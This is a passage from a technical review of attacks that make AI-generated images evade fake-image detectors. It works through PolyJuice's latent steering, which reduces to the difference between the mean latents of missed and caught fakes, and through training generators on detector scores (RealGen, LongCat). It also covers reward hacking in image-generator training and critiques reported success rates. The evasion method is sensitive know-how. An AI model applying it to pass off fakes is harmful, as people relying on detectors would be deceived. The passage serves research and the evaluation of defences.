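TIGA relies on small differences in the target's score. If the target returned only hard labels, it would label all four previews in the example above "fake", and those results could not guide the attack. The attack could still use the surrogates alone. That version succeeded 82.8% of the time, but it produced much worse images and used surrogates that a real attacker might not be able to match.

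A per-image search can also work with hard labels. Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, did this with face classifiers. Their attack starts from the latent of a face that already gets the desired label and moves it towards the latent of the face the attacker wants, querying the classifier to make sure the label doesn't change. Every intermediate image therefore gets the desired label, and more queries only bring the image closer to the wanted face.

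They allowed up to 20,000 queries per image, which would cost $20 at the price they quote for one commercial service (a tenth of a cent per query). On a gender classifier, their attack preserved the face better than a pixel-based version after 500 queries (a similarity of 0.77 compared with 0.55) but worse after 20,000 (0.83 compared with 0.89). These figures overstate how well the attack preserves the face, because they compare its images with the GAN's reconstruction of the wanted face and not with the original photograph. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) lists such reconstruction errors among the method's main weaknesses, along with its need for a generator specialised in one kind of picture.

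## How can one change to a generator affect every image it makes?

Someone who runs a generator can make all its images harder to detect by fixing one of its inputs, by adding the same array of numbers to every latent, or by retraining its weights. Carlini and Farid fixed an input in 2020, which required full access to the detector. PolyJuice, which Dehdashtian and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, adds an array to the latents and needs only the detector's hard labels. Some developers now train generators on detectors' scores to make images more photorealistic, which can also make the images harder to detect.

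### Fixing one input

Let $g(z,w)$ be the image that StyleGAN makes from a high-level input $z$ and a low-level input $w$, both of which are normally random. Carlini and Farid looked for a single $w$ that would give a low score with any $z$:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[f(g(z,w))\big].$$

They started from a random $w$. In each round they drew a new $z$, generated the image, and used the detector's gradient to see how a change in $w$ would affect the score:

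$$w_{i+1} = w_i - \nabla_{w} f(g(z_i, w_i)).$$

(The paper has a plus sign here, which would raise the score under its own definition of $f$.) Each round uses a different image, so changes that help only one image tend to cancel out, as they do when an attacker computes a universal perturbation.

The final $w$ cut the AUC of Wang and colleagues' detector from 0.99 to 0.17. Carlini and Farid compared pairs of images with the same $z$, one with an ordinary $w$ and the other with the adversarial $w$, and found them nearly indistinguishable and equally photorealistic. The attack may have succeeded because $w$ controls fine detail and this detector relied on a fine pattern left by GANs, as Ojha and colleagues later argued.

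The method is hard to apply to newer generators because it needs a gradient that runs back through both the detector and the generator. Computing that gradient takes much more computation for Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses 28 steps per image in the PolyJuice experiments, than for StyleGAN, which makes an image in a single pass. All the images also share the same low-level input, so they lose some of their natural variety.

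### What PolyJuice does

PolyJuice avoids gradients by comparing the fakes that a detector misses with those it catches. It works as follows:

1. Generate a large set of images from varied captions and keep the clean latent of each.
2. Ask the detector for a label for each image, and sort the latents into "missed" and "caught".
3. For each generation step, mix the latents with the amount of noise that is normal at that step.
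4. Find the direction in latent space that depends most strongly on the label.
5. When generating new images, add this direction to the latent at a range of steps.

The first four steps run once for each pair of generator and detector and use tens of thousands of images. The captions come from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes.

The method works only if the fakes a detector misses differ consistently from the ones it catches. Dehdashtian and colleagues plotted the latents of both groups and found a clear shift between them, even though the generator was never trained on what looks real to the detector.

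PolyJuice uses weaker information than a gradient. It uses only the record of which images passed the detector, and relies on the assumption that making other images more like these will help them pass too.

### The direction is a difference between two averages

Dehdashtian and colleagues find the direction using supervised principal component analysis, which identifies the directions along which the data depend most on a label. Ordinary principal component analysis uses no labels and finds the directions along which the data points are most spread out.

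Let the columns of the matrix $Z$ be the $n$ latents, and let $y$ be the list of labels, with 1 for a missed fake and 0 for a caught one. The matrix $H$ centres a list by subtracting its average. The method compares how similar each pair of images is in the chosen direction with how similar their labels are. With a linear measure of similarity, the solution is the set of leading eigenvectors of

$$A = Z H K H Z^\top, \qquad K = y y^\top.$$

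An eigenvector of $A$ is a direction that $A$ stretches without rotating, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. PolyJuice combines the leading eigenvectors, weighted by their eigenvalues, into one direction $\delta$.

With only two labels, the answer is much simpler than this suggests. If $m = ZHy$, then $A = mm^\top$. A matrix of this form has rank one, which means that it has only one eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue, and that eigenvector points along $m$. Writing out $m$ gives

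$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \bar{y})\, z_i = \frac{n_1 n_0}{n}\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average label, $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of missed and caught fakes, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are their average latents. The steering direction is therefore the average latent of the missed fakes minus the average latent of the caught ones, apart from its length and sign. An attacker could compute it with two averages and a subtraction.

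Suppose that each latent has just two numbers. The detector catches the fakes at $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$ and misses those at $(1,2)$ and $(3,2)$. The caught fakes average $(1,0)$ and the missed ones average $(2,2)$, so the difference is $(1,2)$. The full calculation gives the same result:

$$m = -\tfrac12(0,0) - \tfrac12(2,0) + \tfrac12(1,2) + \tfrac12(3,2) = (1,2), \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

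$A$ has eigenvalue 5 in the direction $(1,2)$ and 0 in the perpendicular direction. Ordinary principal component analysis, which ignores the labels, would give roughly $(1, 0.78)$ instead of $(1,2)$. Adding $(1,2)$ to the two caught latents moves them to $(1,2)$ and $(3,2)$, where the missed fakes were.

The zero eigenvalue also affects how to read the PolyJuice paper's two-dimensional plots of latents. If both axes come from this formula, the groups' averages differ along only one of them, and the other is an arbitrary direction with no such difference.

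### Which way is "real"?

The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. If $(1,2)$ is an eigenvector of $A$, so is $(-1,-2)$, and a standard program may return either. Swapping the two labels turns $m$ into $-m$ but leaves $A$ unchanged, so $A$ contains no information about which group is which.

With the wrong sign, steering would move the caught latent at $(0,0)$ to $(-1,-2)$, further from the missed ones. PolyJuice's strength setting is never negative, so it cannot correct this. The direction must already point from the caught fakes towards the missed ones, which subtracting the caught average from the missed average ensures.

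### What an average can miss

The difference between the averages includes everything that distinguishes the two groups, whether or not it affects the detector. In the example, the second number alone separates missed fakes from caught ones. If the detector responds only to that number, the sideways part of the shift changes the picture without helping it evade detection.

The same could happen with real images. In tests by Dehdashtian and colleagues, RINE missed 20.1% of unsteered vehicle pictures and 9.3% of unsteered animal pictures. A set of missed fakes may therefore contain relatively more vehicles, and the direction may partly reflect features that vehicle pictures share. The prompt probably limits this effect, since the generator still follows it after each shift.

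Two groups can also differ but have the same average. Suppose a detector catches fakes of medium brightness and misses both very dark and very bright ones. The missed fakes could have the same average brightness as the caught ones, and PolyJuice would find no direction, although either darkening or brightening an image would fool the detector. Dehdashtian and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence may not be linear. A nonlinear version could detect such a pattern, but converting its result back into a change to the latent would be harder.

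### Adding the direction during generation

At step $t$, the generator first updates the latent with its estimated velocity $v_t$. PolyJuice then adds the direction for that step, $\delta_t$, multiplied by a strength $\lambda_t$:

$$z'_t \;\rightarrow\; z'_t + \lambda_t \delta_t.$$

The remaining rounds can turn the shift into plausible picture content, but they may also undo part of it. When an attack instead adds a fixed pattern to finished pixels, no later step adapts the pattern to the picture.

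Dehdashtian and colleagues add the direction at the same strength throughout one continuous range of steps and leave the other steps unchanged. They choose the strength and range separately for each caption. In successful attacks, stronger shifts tended to cover fewer steps. Most successes used small shifts in the middle of the process, which fits earlier findings that the middle steps matter most in generators of this type. The fast version of FLUX was harder to steer, possibly because it has only four steps at which to add the direction.

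PolyJuice computes a separate direction for each step, but these may be nearly the same direction. To get the latents for step $t$, it mixes each clean latent $z_i$ with random noise $\epsilon_i$, using the generator's weights $a_t$ and $b_t$. The unscaled direction for that step is then

$$m_t = a_t\, m + b_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \bar{y})\,\epsilon_i.$$

If the noise is unrelated to the label, the last sum is zero on average, which leaves the direction for the clean latents, $m$, multiplied by $a_t$. The directions for different steps should therefore differ mainly in length and in how much random error they contain. The error is largest at early steps, where the noise has the most weight. This is consistent with the paper's plots, in which a straight line separates missed from caught fakes better at some steps than at others. All the reported attacks use a separate direction for each step,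 so they don't show whether a single direction would be enough.

### Enlarging the direction

A direction for small images has fewer numbers than the latent of a large image, so PolyJuice fills in the missing values by interpolation, much as an image editor does when it enlarges a photograph. For example, a row with the values 1 and 3 might become 1, 1.67, 2.33 and 3.

Dehdashtian and colleagues expect a direction computed on small images to work on larger ones once it is enlarged, because the autoencoders of recent generators represent images in a similar way at different sizes. Against the detector RINE, enlarged directions did at least as well as directions computed at the higher resolution. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of estimating the larger number of values at that resolution. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of values in the direction,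 each with its own random error. Computing the direction on small images avoids some of this error.

Averaging thousands of latents may also help, because fine detail appears in different places in different pictures and mostly cancels out. Broad properties such as overall brightness and colour are more likely to remain, and these don't depend much on resolution.

### What do steered images look like?

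Dehdashtian and colleagues generated the steered and unsteered versions of each image from the same random latent, so any difference between them comes from the steering. The subject and layout usually stay much the same, but images that fool RINE are often darker than their unsteered versions, and images that fool UFD often have warmer colours. In one example, UFD classified a cartoon of wild animals as fake but a warmer version as real, though both were obviously cartoons.

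These observations come from examples rather than measurements of brightness or colour across all the images. They also don't show that darkness or warmth fools the detector. A simple test would be to darken unsteered fakes by the same amount and see whether RINE then classifies them as real. If it does, an attacker could get some of the same effect with an ordinary photo editor.

Steering did not noticeably reduce image quality in the tests that measured it. For the fast version of FLUX, steered against RINE, Dehdashtian and colleagues compared 50,000 steered and 50,000 unsteered images with real photographs. The FID was 17.23 with steering and 17.65 without (lower is better). For the slower version, they measured quality and fit to the prompt with CLIP-based scores, which also barely changed. The quality score fell at most from 0.866 to 0.850.

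All these figures are for FLUX, though. The largest gains in success rate came from Stable Diffusion 3.5, for which the paper shows example images but doesn't give quality scores. Those gains were much larger than the moderate one on FLUX, so the images may not have kept the same quality.

### Does steering hide the generator's fingerprint?

Dehdashtian and colleagues also looked at the fingerprints that generators leave in an image's fine detail. They used a denoising filter to separate each image's residue from its content, averaged the residues and plotted their frequencies. The plot for unsteered images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 differed clearly from the plot for real photographs. The plot for steered images that had fooled UFD was closer to that of the photographs, and the two versions of FLUX showed a similar change. The researchers conclude that steering disguises the fingerprint.

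The comparison was made by eye, so the fingerprint may not have faded. Even if it did, that may not be why the images passed. Unsteered images that UFD missed also carried the fingerprint, so it didn't stop them from passing. UFD is based on CLIP and should depend less on fine detail than convolutional detectors do. Traces in the highest frequencies are also fragile, and resizing an image may erase them, according to *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022).

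The fingerprint could matter more for detectors that rely on fine detail. Zhou and colleagues found that StealthDiffusion was more effective when it imitated the frequencies of photographs. PolyJuice has no component for imitating them, so any effect it has on the fingerprint is a by-product of moving towards the missed fakes.

Another plot suggests that steering can produce fakes unlike those that would have passed anyway. Dehdashtian and colleagues mapped images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 according to their CLIP features. In one region of the map that UFD classified as real, the unsteered generator produced hardly any images, but steered images did appear. Although the steering direction comes from fakes that went undetected without steering, a large enough shift can produce images outside the range of those fakes.

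### Why the same change can work on so many images

Universal attacks may work because detectors learn shortcuts from their training data. If most real images in a training set are compressed and most fakes are not, a detector may learn to treat signs of compression as evidence that an image is real. Compressing any fake then makes that detector more likely to classify it as real, whatever the image shows.

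Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, tested this directly. For an image $x$ and an ordinary edit $T$, such as compression, they measured the change in the detector's score:

$$\Delta_T(x) = f(T(x)) - f(x).$$

A biased detector responds to edits differently from one that merely lacks robustness. If the detector lacks robustness and an edit destroys useful evidence, scores for real and fake images move towards the middle from opposite sides. If the detector is biased, the edit pushes both groups towards the same label.

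The researchers trained CLIP-based detectors on 800 photographs and 800 matching fakes from FLUX, then compressed test images to various degrees. When the training photographs had been compressed but the fakes had not, compressing the test images lowered the scores of fakes by an average of 0.57 and those of real photographs by 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. When both groups had been compressed at random during training, the average changes were only −0.03 for fakes and +0.08 for photographs. The effect of the same edit therefore depended on how the training data had been prepared.

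Ricker and colleagues also tested six published detectors, including RINE and UFD. RINE tended to accept fakes as real after they were converted to greyscale. The researchers suggest that the intermediate CLIP layers it uses are more sensitive to colour. UFD had no strong bias of this kind, but it gave lower scores to images that had been shrunk. These results show that simple properties of a whole image can change these detectors' scores, which makes it more plausible that dark or warm images fool them. The study doesn't confirm this, because none of the edits changed brightness or colour temperature.

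### Changing the generator's weights

Steering leaves the generator unchanged, and the user can turn it off. Retraining changes the generator's weights, so it affects every image from the first generation step and requires no search for a strength setting. *TIGA* lists retraining and partial fine-tuning of generators among the existing ways to evade detectors.

In *RealGen*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove the smooth skin and oily shine typical of many AI-generated portraits. Earlier projects had trained generators on models of human preference, but people often prefer polished, artistic pictures to realistic ones. Ye and colleagues instead used detectors to measure realism, reasoning that a more realistic image should be harder to recognise as fake.

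RealGen has two parts: a language model that expands the user's prompt, and a version of FLUX that makes the picture. Its training reward combines three scores:

- **Visible flaws:** Forensic-Chat, a vision-language model trained as a detector, estimates how likely the image is to be real from visible features such as skin, hands and background blur.
- **Hidden traces:** OmniAID, another detector, responds to less visible traces such as unusual noise.
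- **Fit to the prompt:** a version of CLIP checks that the image still matches the text.

The training method, called GRPO, generates a group of $N$ images for a prompt and compares them with one another. Image $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \sum_{k} \frac{r_i^k - \mathrm{mean}(r^k)}{\mathrm{std}(r^k)},$$

where $r_i^k$ is its score on reward $k$, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training then makes results with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

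Suppose one detector gives four images "real" probabilities of 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.06. Their advantages on that reward are about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Probabilities ten times higher would give the same advantages. The generator can learn from a detector that classifies every image as fake, as long as some images score slightly less fake than others. If the detector gave only hard "real" or "fake" labels, four "fake" labels would give the generator nothing to learn from. GRPO needs the detector's scores but not its gradients.

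Ye and colleagues first trained the language model while keeping the image generator fixed. The language model learned to add scene details, mention flaws, and include phrases such as "shot on iPhone". They then trained the image generator while keeping the language model fixed. The detectors scored only finished images.

The prompt rewriting may work partly by changing the photographic style. If a detector gives polished images higher fake scores, as Willi and colleagues found for CLIP-based detectors, asking for a casual phone picture would lower the score even if the generator left the same traces as before.

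### Is a less detectable image more realistic?

Ye and colleagues tested the results with two models that were not used in training, the detector Effort and OpenAI's GPT-5. They asked GPT-5 to choose the more realistic of two images, one generated and one a real photograph of a similar scene. The table gives the average probability of "real" from each detector and how often GPT-5 chose the generated image.

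| Generator | Forensic-Chat (used in training) | OmniAID (used in training) | Effort | GPT-5 chose it over a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, before training | 40.9% | 21.3% | 14.9% | 12.6% |
| RealGen, without prompt rewriting | 70.6% | 37.9% | 31.7% | 43.4% |
| RealGen, with prompt rewriting | 80.8% | 47.2% | 38.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 75.6% | 33.6% | 5.7% | 33.7% |
| Nano-Banana | 46.4% | 31.0% | 11.7% | 42.2% |

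RealGen improved on every measure, and GPT-5 could no longer reliably pick out the photograph when RealGen was used with prompt rewriting. Ye and colleagues argue that the results from the two independent judges show that the images became more realistic, and that the generator did not just learn to exploit the detectors used in training.

The GPT-5 comparison supports this better than Effort's scores do. Adversarial changes often transfer between detectors, so a higher score from an unfamiliar detector could also mean that it shares a weakness with the others. However, GPT-5 is only a stand-in for human viewers, and the detector figures are average probabilities, not success rates.

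The other generators in the table suggest that images can look more realistic while keeping, or even gaining, the traces that a detector responds to. GPT-5 chose Nano-Banana's images over photographs more than three times as often as it chose the original FLUX's, but Effort rated Nano-Banana's images slightly less likely to be real. The same happened when Ye and colleagues trained FLUX on PickScore, a model of human preferences, instead of on detectors. GPT-5 then chose FLUX's images over photographs 23.0% of the time, up from 12.6%, while Effort's average probability of "real" fell from 14.9% to 12.8%.

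In theory, perfectly realistic images would also evade every detector. If a generator's images had exactly the same statistical distribution as real photographs, every detector would give both groups the same distribution of scores, and its AUC would be 0.5. But the images would have to match photographs in everything a detector could measure, including details people cannot see.

A generator can reduce a single detector's AUC to 0.5 without making realistic images. If a detector used only brightness, for example, cartoons with the same range of brightness as photographs would be enough. This is why the cartoon that fooled UFD is a success for PolyJuice but would be a failure for RealGen. A generator has fewer such shortcuts when it has to fool a more varied set of detectors.

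### Training on detectors in ordinary products

At least one publicly released generator has already been trained with a detector reward. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes an open model whose final training stage rewarded images using an AI-image detector, along with measures of distortion, human preference and legible text. The developers wanted images with the texture of the physical world. They also used a detector to remove AI-generated pictures from the training data, because even a small share gave the model's images a "plastic" or "greasy" look.

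If training a generator with a detector's score as a reward makes its images harder to detect in general, anyone who downloads the model can produce such images without running an attack. The detector's task is the same whatever the developers intended, but their aims affect which other rewards the training includes. Those rewards can keep the generator from sacrificing image quality or fit to the prompt for a better detector score.

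A generator can learn to raise its score on a fixed reward without producing better pictures, which researchers call reward hacking. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training on existing rewards did not meaningfully improve results on a separate check, in which a vision-language model looks for unrealistic artefacts. The finding concerns rewards in general, but a generator could exploit a detector's score in the same way.

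Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, tried to prevent this by updating the reward model during training. In one version, they started with PickScore and compared its average scores for generated images and high-quality reference images. Whenever the generated images scored higher, they took this as a sign of reward hacking and retrained the reward model to tell the two groups apart. The resulting generator had almost the same PickScore as one trained on the fixed reward (22.78 compared with 22.82), but human raters preferred its image quality in 70% of comparisons.

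In another version, which is closer to a detector, Mao and colleagues put a small classifier on top of DINOv2, a frozen image encoder, and kept training the classifier to separate generated images from the references while the generator learned to fool it. This continued training gives the generator less chance to settle on one fixed weakness. But what the classifier learns depends on the references, which in these experiments came from another generator, Qwen-Image. The classifier therefore rewarded images for looking like Qwen-Image's rather than for looking like photographs.

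## How strong is the evidence that steering works on any image?

Steering raised the success rate in all 18 combinations of generator, detector and resolution in the main PolyJuice experiment. On average, steered images passed as real about 90% of the time, compared with a little over half the time for unsteered images. However, the steered rate almost certainly counts the best of several attempts per caption, while the unsteered rate counts a single attempt. There is good evidence that one set of steering directions works for many captions and resolutions, but nobody has shown that one direction works against several detectors or in several generators.

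### The main results

Dehdashtian and colleagues used three generators: Stable Diffusion 3.5, the 50-step FLUX-dev and the 4-step FLUX-schnell. They computed the directions from captions in COCO's training set and tested them on 1,000 captions from its validation set. For the two higher resolutions, they enlarged the directions computed at the lowest one. The table gives the success rates.

| Generator and resolution | UFD, unsteered | UFD, steered | RINE, unsteered | RINE, steered |
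|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, 256 pixels | 12.8% | 80.6% | 15.3% | 99.7% |
| FLUX-dev, 256 | 67.6% | 96.3% | 52.4% | 81.2% |
| FLUX-schnell, 256 | 61.7% | 83.4% | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, 512 | 30.5% | 85.0% | 26.7% | 99.6% |
| FLUX-dev, 512 | 84.0% | 98.9% | 77.2% | 96.7% |
| FLUX-schnell, 512 | 72.7% | 85.1% | 62.9% | 84.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, 1024 | 59.3% | 93.3% | 51.0% | 99.8% |
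| FLUX-dev, 1024 | 75.6% | 98.4% | 82.4% | 94.9% |
| FLUX-schnell, 1024 | 72.1% | 84.0% | 69.8% | 95.6% |
| **Average** | 59.6% | 89.4% | 53.7% | 91.7% |

With 1,000 captions, sampling error is about plus or minus three percentage points, so even the smallest gain, from 72.1% to 84.0%, is too large to be sampling error. The "up to 84%" in the abstract by Dehdashtian and colleagues is the largest of the 18 gains, a rise from 15.3% to 99.7%. The average gains were 30 points against UFD and 38 against RINE.

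Stable Diffusion 3.5 accounts for much of this. Its average gain was 52 points against UFD and 69 against RINE, while the two versions of FLUX gained between 15 and 25. FLUX had less room to improve, since most of its images already evaded detection without steering. At 512 pixels, FLUX-dev gained 14.9 of a possible 16 points against UFD. But limited room doesn't fully explain the smaller gains, because FLUX-schnell gained only 11.9 of a possible 27.9 points against UFD at 1024 pixels. The detector still caught more than half of the fakes it had caught before.

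### Several attempts against one

For each caption, PolyJuice searches for a steering strength and a range of steps that deceive the detector, up to a maximum number of attempts that Dehdashtian and colleagues call the "budget". They say that most of the successful attacks turned up within a few attempts, for example ten, but don't give the size of the budget.

The paper appears to count a caption as a success if any attempt passes. It doesn't say so outright, but its chart of how many attempts the successes took is hard to explain otherwise. The unsteered baseline had only one attempt per caption. All images used the same random seed, so without steering, further attempts would produce the same picture.

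A fairer baseline would give the unsteered generator the same number of attempts, each with a new random latent. Its success rate has a ceiling that follows from the published figures. Let $p_i$ be the chance that an unsteered image for caption $i$ passes, and $\bar{p}$ the average over captions. If the attempts for each caption are independent, the share of captions with at least one success in $k$ attempts is

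$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar{p})^k.$$

The two sides are equal only if every caption has the same chance of passing. If some captions nearly always pass and others almost never do, retrying helps much less.

| Generator, detector and resolution | One unsteered image | Ceiling for 2 attempts | Ceiling for 10 attempts | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, RINE, 256 | 15.3% | 28.3% | 81.0% | 99.7% |
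| Stable Diffusion 3.5, UFD, 256 | 12.8% | 24.0% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| FLUX-dev, RINE, 256 | 52.4% | 77.3% | 99.9% | 81.2% |
| FLUX-schnell, UFD, 1024 | 72.1% | 92.2% | above 99.9% | 84.0% |

For FLUX, trying a few new random latents might work as well as steering. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 against RINE, matching steering would take at least 35 new latents per caption, so steering probably has a large effect of its own there, unless it was also allowed that many attempts. The comparison also leaves out that steering usually keeps the subject and layout of the original picture, whereas a new latent gives a different picture.

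The search could also succeed without a good direction, just by altering the image in many ways until one gets past the detector. Repeating it with random directions of the same length would test this. The published tables don't include that control, but they do include a partial substitute, a comparison of two kinds of directions. At 512 pixels, images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 got past RINE 77.6% of the time with directions computed at that resolution and 99.6% of the time with enlarged ones. If both runs had the same search budget, the 22-point difference must come from the directions.

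The attack is still realistic, because an attacker who can query a detector can also try several settings. But an attacker who applied one fixed setting to every image should expect a lower success rate.

### Other subjects and other prompts

Steering worked on all five kinds of subject that Dehdashtian and colleagues counted separately: people, animals, food, vehicles and furniture. The gains ranged from 44 points (food) to 64 (vehicles) against UFD, and from 59 (vehicles) to 81 (animals) against RINE. This is reassuring, because a direction that worked only by making every image look slightly more like one subject would probably have failed on some of the others.

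However, the category figures don't fit the main results. Their unsteered pass rates match those of Stable Diffusion 3.5 at 256 pixels, where steered images passed RINE for 99.7% of captions. But the highest steered pass rate for any category is 90.7%, and the rate for pictures of people is 83.5%. No mix of these categories could average 99.7%, so the category figures must come from a different run. A smaller query budget would explain the gap. If that is the cause, the category figures may be closer to what an attacker with few queries could expect.

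The COCO captions used to compute the directions cover the same kinds of everyday scenes as the test captions. As a harder test, Dehdashtian and colleagues tried directions computed from COCO on some prompts from PartiPrompts, a set written for testing text-to-image generators.

| Generator | UFD, unsteered | UFD, steered | RINE, unsteered | RINE, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 13% | 75% | 8% | 100% |
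| FLUX-dev | 78% | 96% | 42% | 86% |
| FLUX-schnell | 61% | 84% | 31% | 56% |

Five of the six steered rates are above the COCO rates at 256 pixels or no more than six points below them. The exception is FLUX-schnell against RINE, at 56% compared with 73.8% on COCO. The steered rates are all whole percentages, which would fit a sample of about 100 prompts, and with so few, a difference of several points means little. These results are the best evidence that the directions don't depend on the captions used to compute them. The evidence would be stronger if someone computed directions from, for example, pictures without people and tested them only on portraits.

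### Other resolutions

Dehdashtian and colleagues compared enlarged directions with native ones only against RINE and only at 512 pixels. The difference was large for Stable Diffusion 3.5 but smaller for the FLUX models. Enlarged directions scored 96.7% and native ones 95.7% for FLUX-dev, while the scores for FLUX-schnell were 84.1% and 79.9%.

Steering accounts for less of the success at high resolution, where many unsteered images also pass. Stable Diffusion 3.5's steered images passed UFD 80.6% of the time at 256 pixels and 93.3% at 1024. The rate for its unsteered images rose more, from 12.8% to 59.3%, so the gain from steering fell by half, from 68 percentage points to 34.

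### Other detectors and generators

Four more detectors also missed far more fakes after steering. Dehdashtian and colleagues tested them only with Stable Diffusion 3.5, the generator that gained most from steering in the main experiment.

| Detector | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| CoDE | 43.3% | 100% |
| DRCT | 25.3% | 100% |
| NPR | 6.0% | 87.6% |
| FatFormer | 5.5% | 62.1% |

The NPR result is the most informative of these because UFD and RINE both use CLIP, while NPR detects traces that generators leave when they enlarge an image internally. The result suggests either that steering can also disturb fine detail or that many kinds of change would flip NPR's classifications.

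Each detector again had its own directions, with darker images fooling RINE and warmer ones fooling UFD, so a single direction might not transfer between detectors. However, *Where Detectors Fail* gives some evidence that detectors may share weaknesses that a single change could exploit. It fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 separately against three detectors (a ResNet-50, UnivFD and DRCT), using the detectors' gradients to make the model's images hard to detect. In a plot of the ResNet-50's features, the three sets of images largely overlapped. But the plot covers only one detector's features and doesn't measure how often the attack fools a detector it never used.

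Like UFD, the targets NPR and DRCT lag behind newer detectors. In *Where Detectors Fail*, NPR averaged 61.9% balanced accuracy over seven benchmarks, and a version of DRCT averaged 70.9%. The best detector in that comparison, which uses DINOv2 and different training data, averaged 93.9%.

Dehdashtian and colleagues did not test the attack on any commercial detectors either, although they present it as suitable for them and two of the five researchers worked at Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection. They ran public detectors on their own machines and used only the hard labels. This fairly simulates what a commercial service might return, but such a service may also limit queries or combine several detectors.

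All three generators use flow matching, and two are versions of FLUX. Awad and colleagues point out that PolyJuice may be restricted to certain families of generator because it intervenes in the generation process. The results also do not include a test of whether a direction computed for one generator works in another, which would be easy to try with the two versions of FLUX.

### Detectors recalibrated for the generator

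An operator who knows which generator an attacker uses can set the detector's threshold for that generator. Dehdashtian and colleagues did this for each generator, using COCO photographs and the generator's unsteered images. They then collected new labels from the recalibrated detector and computed new directions. The table gives the success rates at 256 pixels.

| Generator | UFD, unsteered | UFD, steered | RINE, unsteered | RINE, steered |
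|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 18.3% | 90.8% | 8.0% | 64.8% |
| FLUX-dev | 33.7% | 82.1% | 21.8% | 86.6% |
| FLUX-schnell | 40.0% | 64.9% | 20.5% | 29.3% |

(The paper gives the gain for Stable Diffusion 3.5 against RINE as 52 points, but the two rates differ by 56.8, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.)

At this resolution, recalibration cut RINE's average miss rate for steered images from 84.9% to 60.2%, and UFD's by less, from 86.8% to 79.3%. Against the recalibrated RINE, steering FLUX-schnell gained only 8.8 points, despite the extra attempts.

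Unexpectedly, steered FLUX-dev images got past RINE more often after recalibration (86.6%) than before (81.2%). The threshold must have become stricter, because RINE missed far fewer unsteered images. A stricter threshold cannot help an image pass, so either the new steering directions were better or the search was longer. Differences of about five points between PolyJuice results may therefore reflect variation between runs rather than the strength of the detector.

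Dehdashtian and colleagues overstate this by calling it an extreme case. They changed only the threshold, so the detector learned nothing new about the generator's images. Their separate experiments with steered images in the calibration data concern defence.

### The comparison with a per-image attack

PolyJuice also beat DiffPGD, the per-image attack by Xue and colleagues. Dehdashtian and colleagues attacked RINE without its gradients by training a ResNet-50 to imitate RINE's responses and running DiffPGD on that surrogate. Every attack fooled the surrogate, but many failed against RINE.

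| Images shown to RINE | FLUX-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 52.4% | 15.3% |
| DiffPGD, perturbed image | 57.2% | 23.5% |
| DiffPGD, cleaned copy | 70.1% | 32.1% |
| PolyJuice | 81.2% | 99.7% |

This doesn't contradict the rule that the best per-image attack is at least as strong as the best universal one, because the two attacks had different access to RINE. PolyJuice used RINE's labels to compute its directions and to choose the settings for each caption, while DiffPGD computed its changes using the surrogate. The per-image attacks in the study by Awad and colleagues had full access to RINE and fooled it completely on images from all five of the study's generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, so a universal attack could not have done better on those images.

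The ResNet-50 surrogate was also a poor choice, because it is a convolutional network while RINE uses CLIP, and perturbations rarely transfer between the two kinds of model. Tricker fooled RINE far more often when its surrogate also used CLIP, which suggests that a CLIP-based surrogate could have closed much of the gap here too.

PolyJuice is better than one attack transferred from one badly matched surrogate. To show that it is better than black-box per-image attacks, researchers would have to compare it with a per-image search that also uses hard labels and makes the same number of queries.

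### How much do the quality measures cover?

Besides FID, Dehdashtian and colleagues used several measures to compare 50,000 FLUX-schnell images, steered against RINE, with photographs. Precision, the share of generated images that are close to real ones, barely changed, from 0.495 without steering to 0.485 with it. Coverage, the share of real images with a generated one nearby, fell from 0.801 to 0.794. Density, which is higher when generated images fall where photographs are most tightly clustered, rose from 0.585 to 0.764. For FLUX-dev, the largest drop in the CLIP-based score for how well images match their prompts was 0.17, from 30.86 to 30.69.

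These scores are averages over whole sets of images, and many FLUX images would have passed as real without steering. Against UFD at 512 pixels, 84.0% of FLUX-dev images did. If the search left those images nearly unchanged, their scores could hide damage to the minority that needed strong steering. Separate scores for the images whose label changed from "fake" to "real" would be more informative.

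The CLIP-based quality scores are also less reliable for UFD and RINE, because these detectors classify images by their CLIP features. A change that exploits a flaw in CLIP could make both the detector and the quality score wrong. Human ratings would avoid this problem, and would be most useful for Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has no quality scores.

*WildFakeToolBench* (2026) describes a suitable kind of test for the open question of whether simply darkening or warming an image would work as well as steering it. Its developers used AI agents to collect image-processing methods from forums, software repositories and photography tutorials, then applied them to images from five generators. They kept the results with a structural similarity of at least 0.75 and tested six detectors on them. Feedback from the detectors did not influence the choice of tools or settings.

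### An attempt with video

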